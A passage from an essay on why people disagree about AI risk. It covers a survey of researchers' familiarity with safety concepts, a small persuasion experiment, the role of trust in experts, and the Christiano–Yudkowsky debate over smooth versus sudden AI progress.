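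Field thinks some of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among those who knew a lot about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the links between familiarity and opinion were often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

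Differences in training could produce this pattern even if no one is ignorant. Safety researchers learn to think about very advanced future systems, while engineers learn to distrust claims they can't test on current systems. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so each group knew more about the subject that supported its view.

Selection could also produce it, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship for people interested in AI safety. Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

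Field ran one small experiment that helps a little to separate these explanations. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random: a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology, a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions barely moved, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. If people were skeptical only because they hadn't met the arguments, Russell's summary should have had more effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the questions that followed, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

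Trust is harder to rule out as an explanation for the disagreement. Respondents rated Russell's text the most convincing, perhaps because he is a well-known expert. In the eight-week experiment, each side would have learned most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Someone who can't check a technical argument has to decide whom to believe, so two people who use the same method but trust different experts could disagree for decades.

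Some of the written answers reverse the usual pairing of method and opinion, because the alarming reading relied on a trend and the respondents who doubted it wanted to know about causes. One complained that the reading had extrapolated naively from a graph and said trends can't be used to predict the future. Another compared such reasoning to Kurzweil's.

### How far an argument can move someone

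People who think method is the real source of disagreement can reasonably reply that it can determine how much each argument changes someone's mind, even if it may not determine which arguments people discuss. Someone who starts from a low base rate and distrusts long chains of reasoning may accept every step of an argument that AI is dangerous and still become only slightly more worried.

In his answer about the chimpanzees, Christiano wrote that the probability of his explanation limits how much the example should change anyone's mind. Suppose that, if AI progress is smooth, there is a 50 percent chance that evolution would have produced the jump to humans anyway, for the reasons he gave. The jump is then at most twice as likely if AI progress is sudden, so it can at most double the odds of sudden progress. If two people agree on this reading of the chimpanzee example, but one began with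 a 10 percent probability of sudden progress and the other with 50 percent, the first should go no higher than 18 percent, while the second could reach 67 percent.

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's essay treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it, then looked for ways each counterexample might not apply. An essay that started from sudden progress could explain away the evidence for smooth progress just as easily. Astral Codex Ten defends the default with an analogy. After a thousand miles of gentle slope, you need more evidence to expect a cliff just out of sight than to expect more slope. That is reasonable if AI belongs in the same reference class as earlier technologies. People have to consider how AI works to decide whether it does, so a disagreement about defaults is partly about AI itself.

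Readers' reactions to the exchange offer a little evidence about who can be persuaded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first fell by about 4 percent after the debate, to 69 percent. In an informal survey using a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7. Regular forecasters may well have been harder to persuade, as the reply about method implies. But the two scales aren't comparable, and the people who answered the survey may have trusted Yudkowsky more to begin with.
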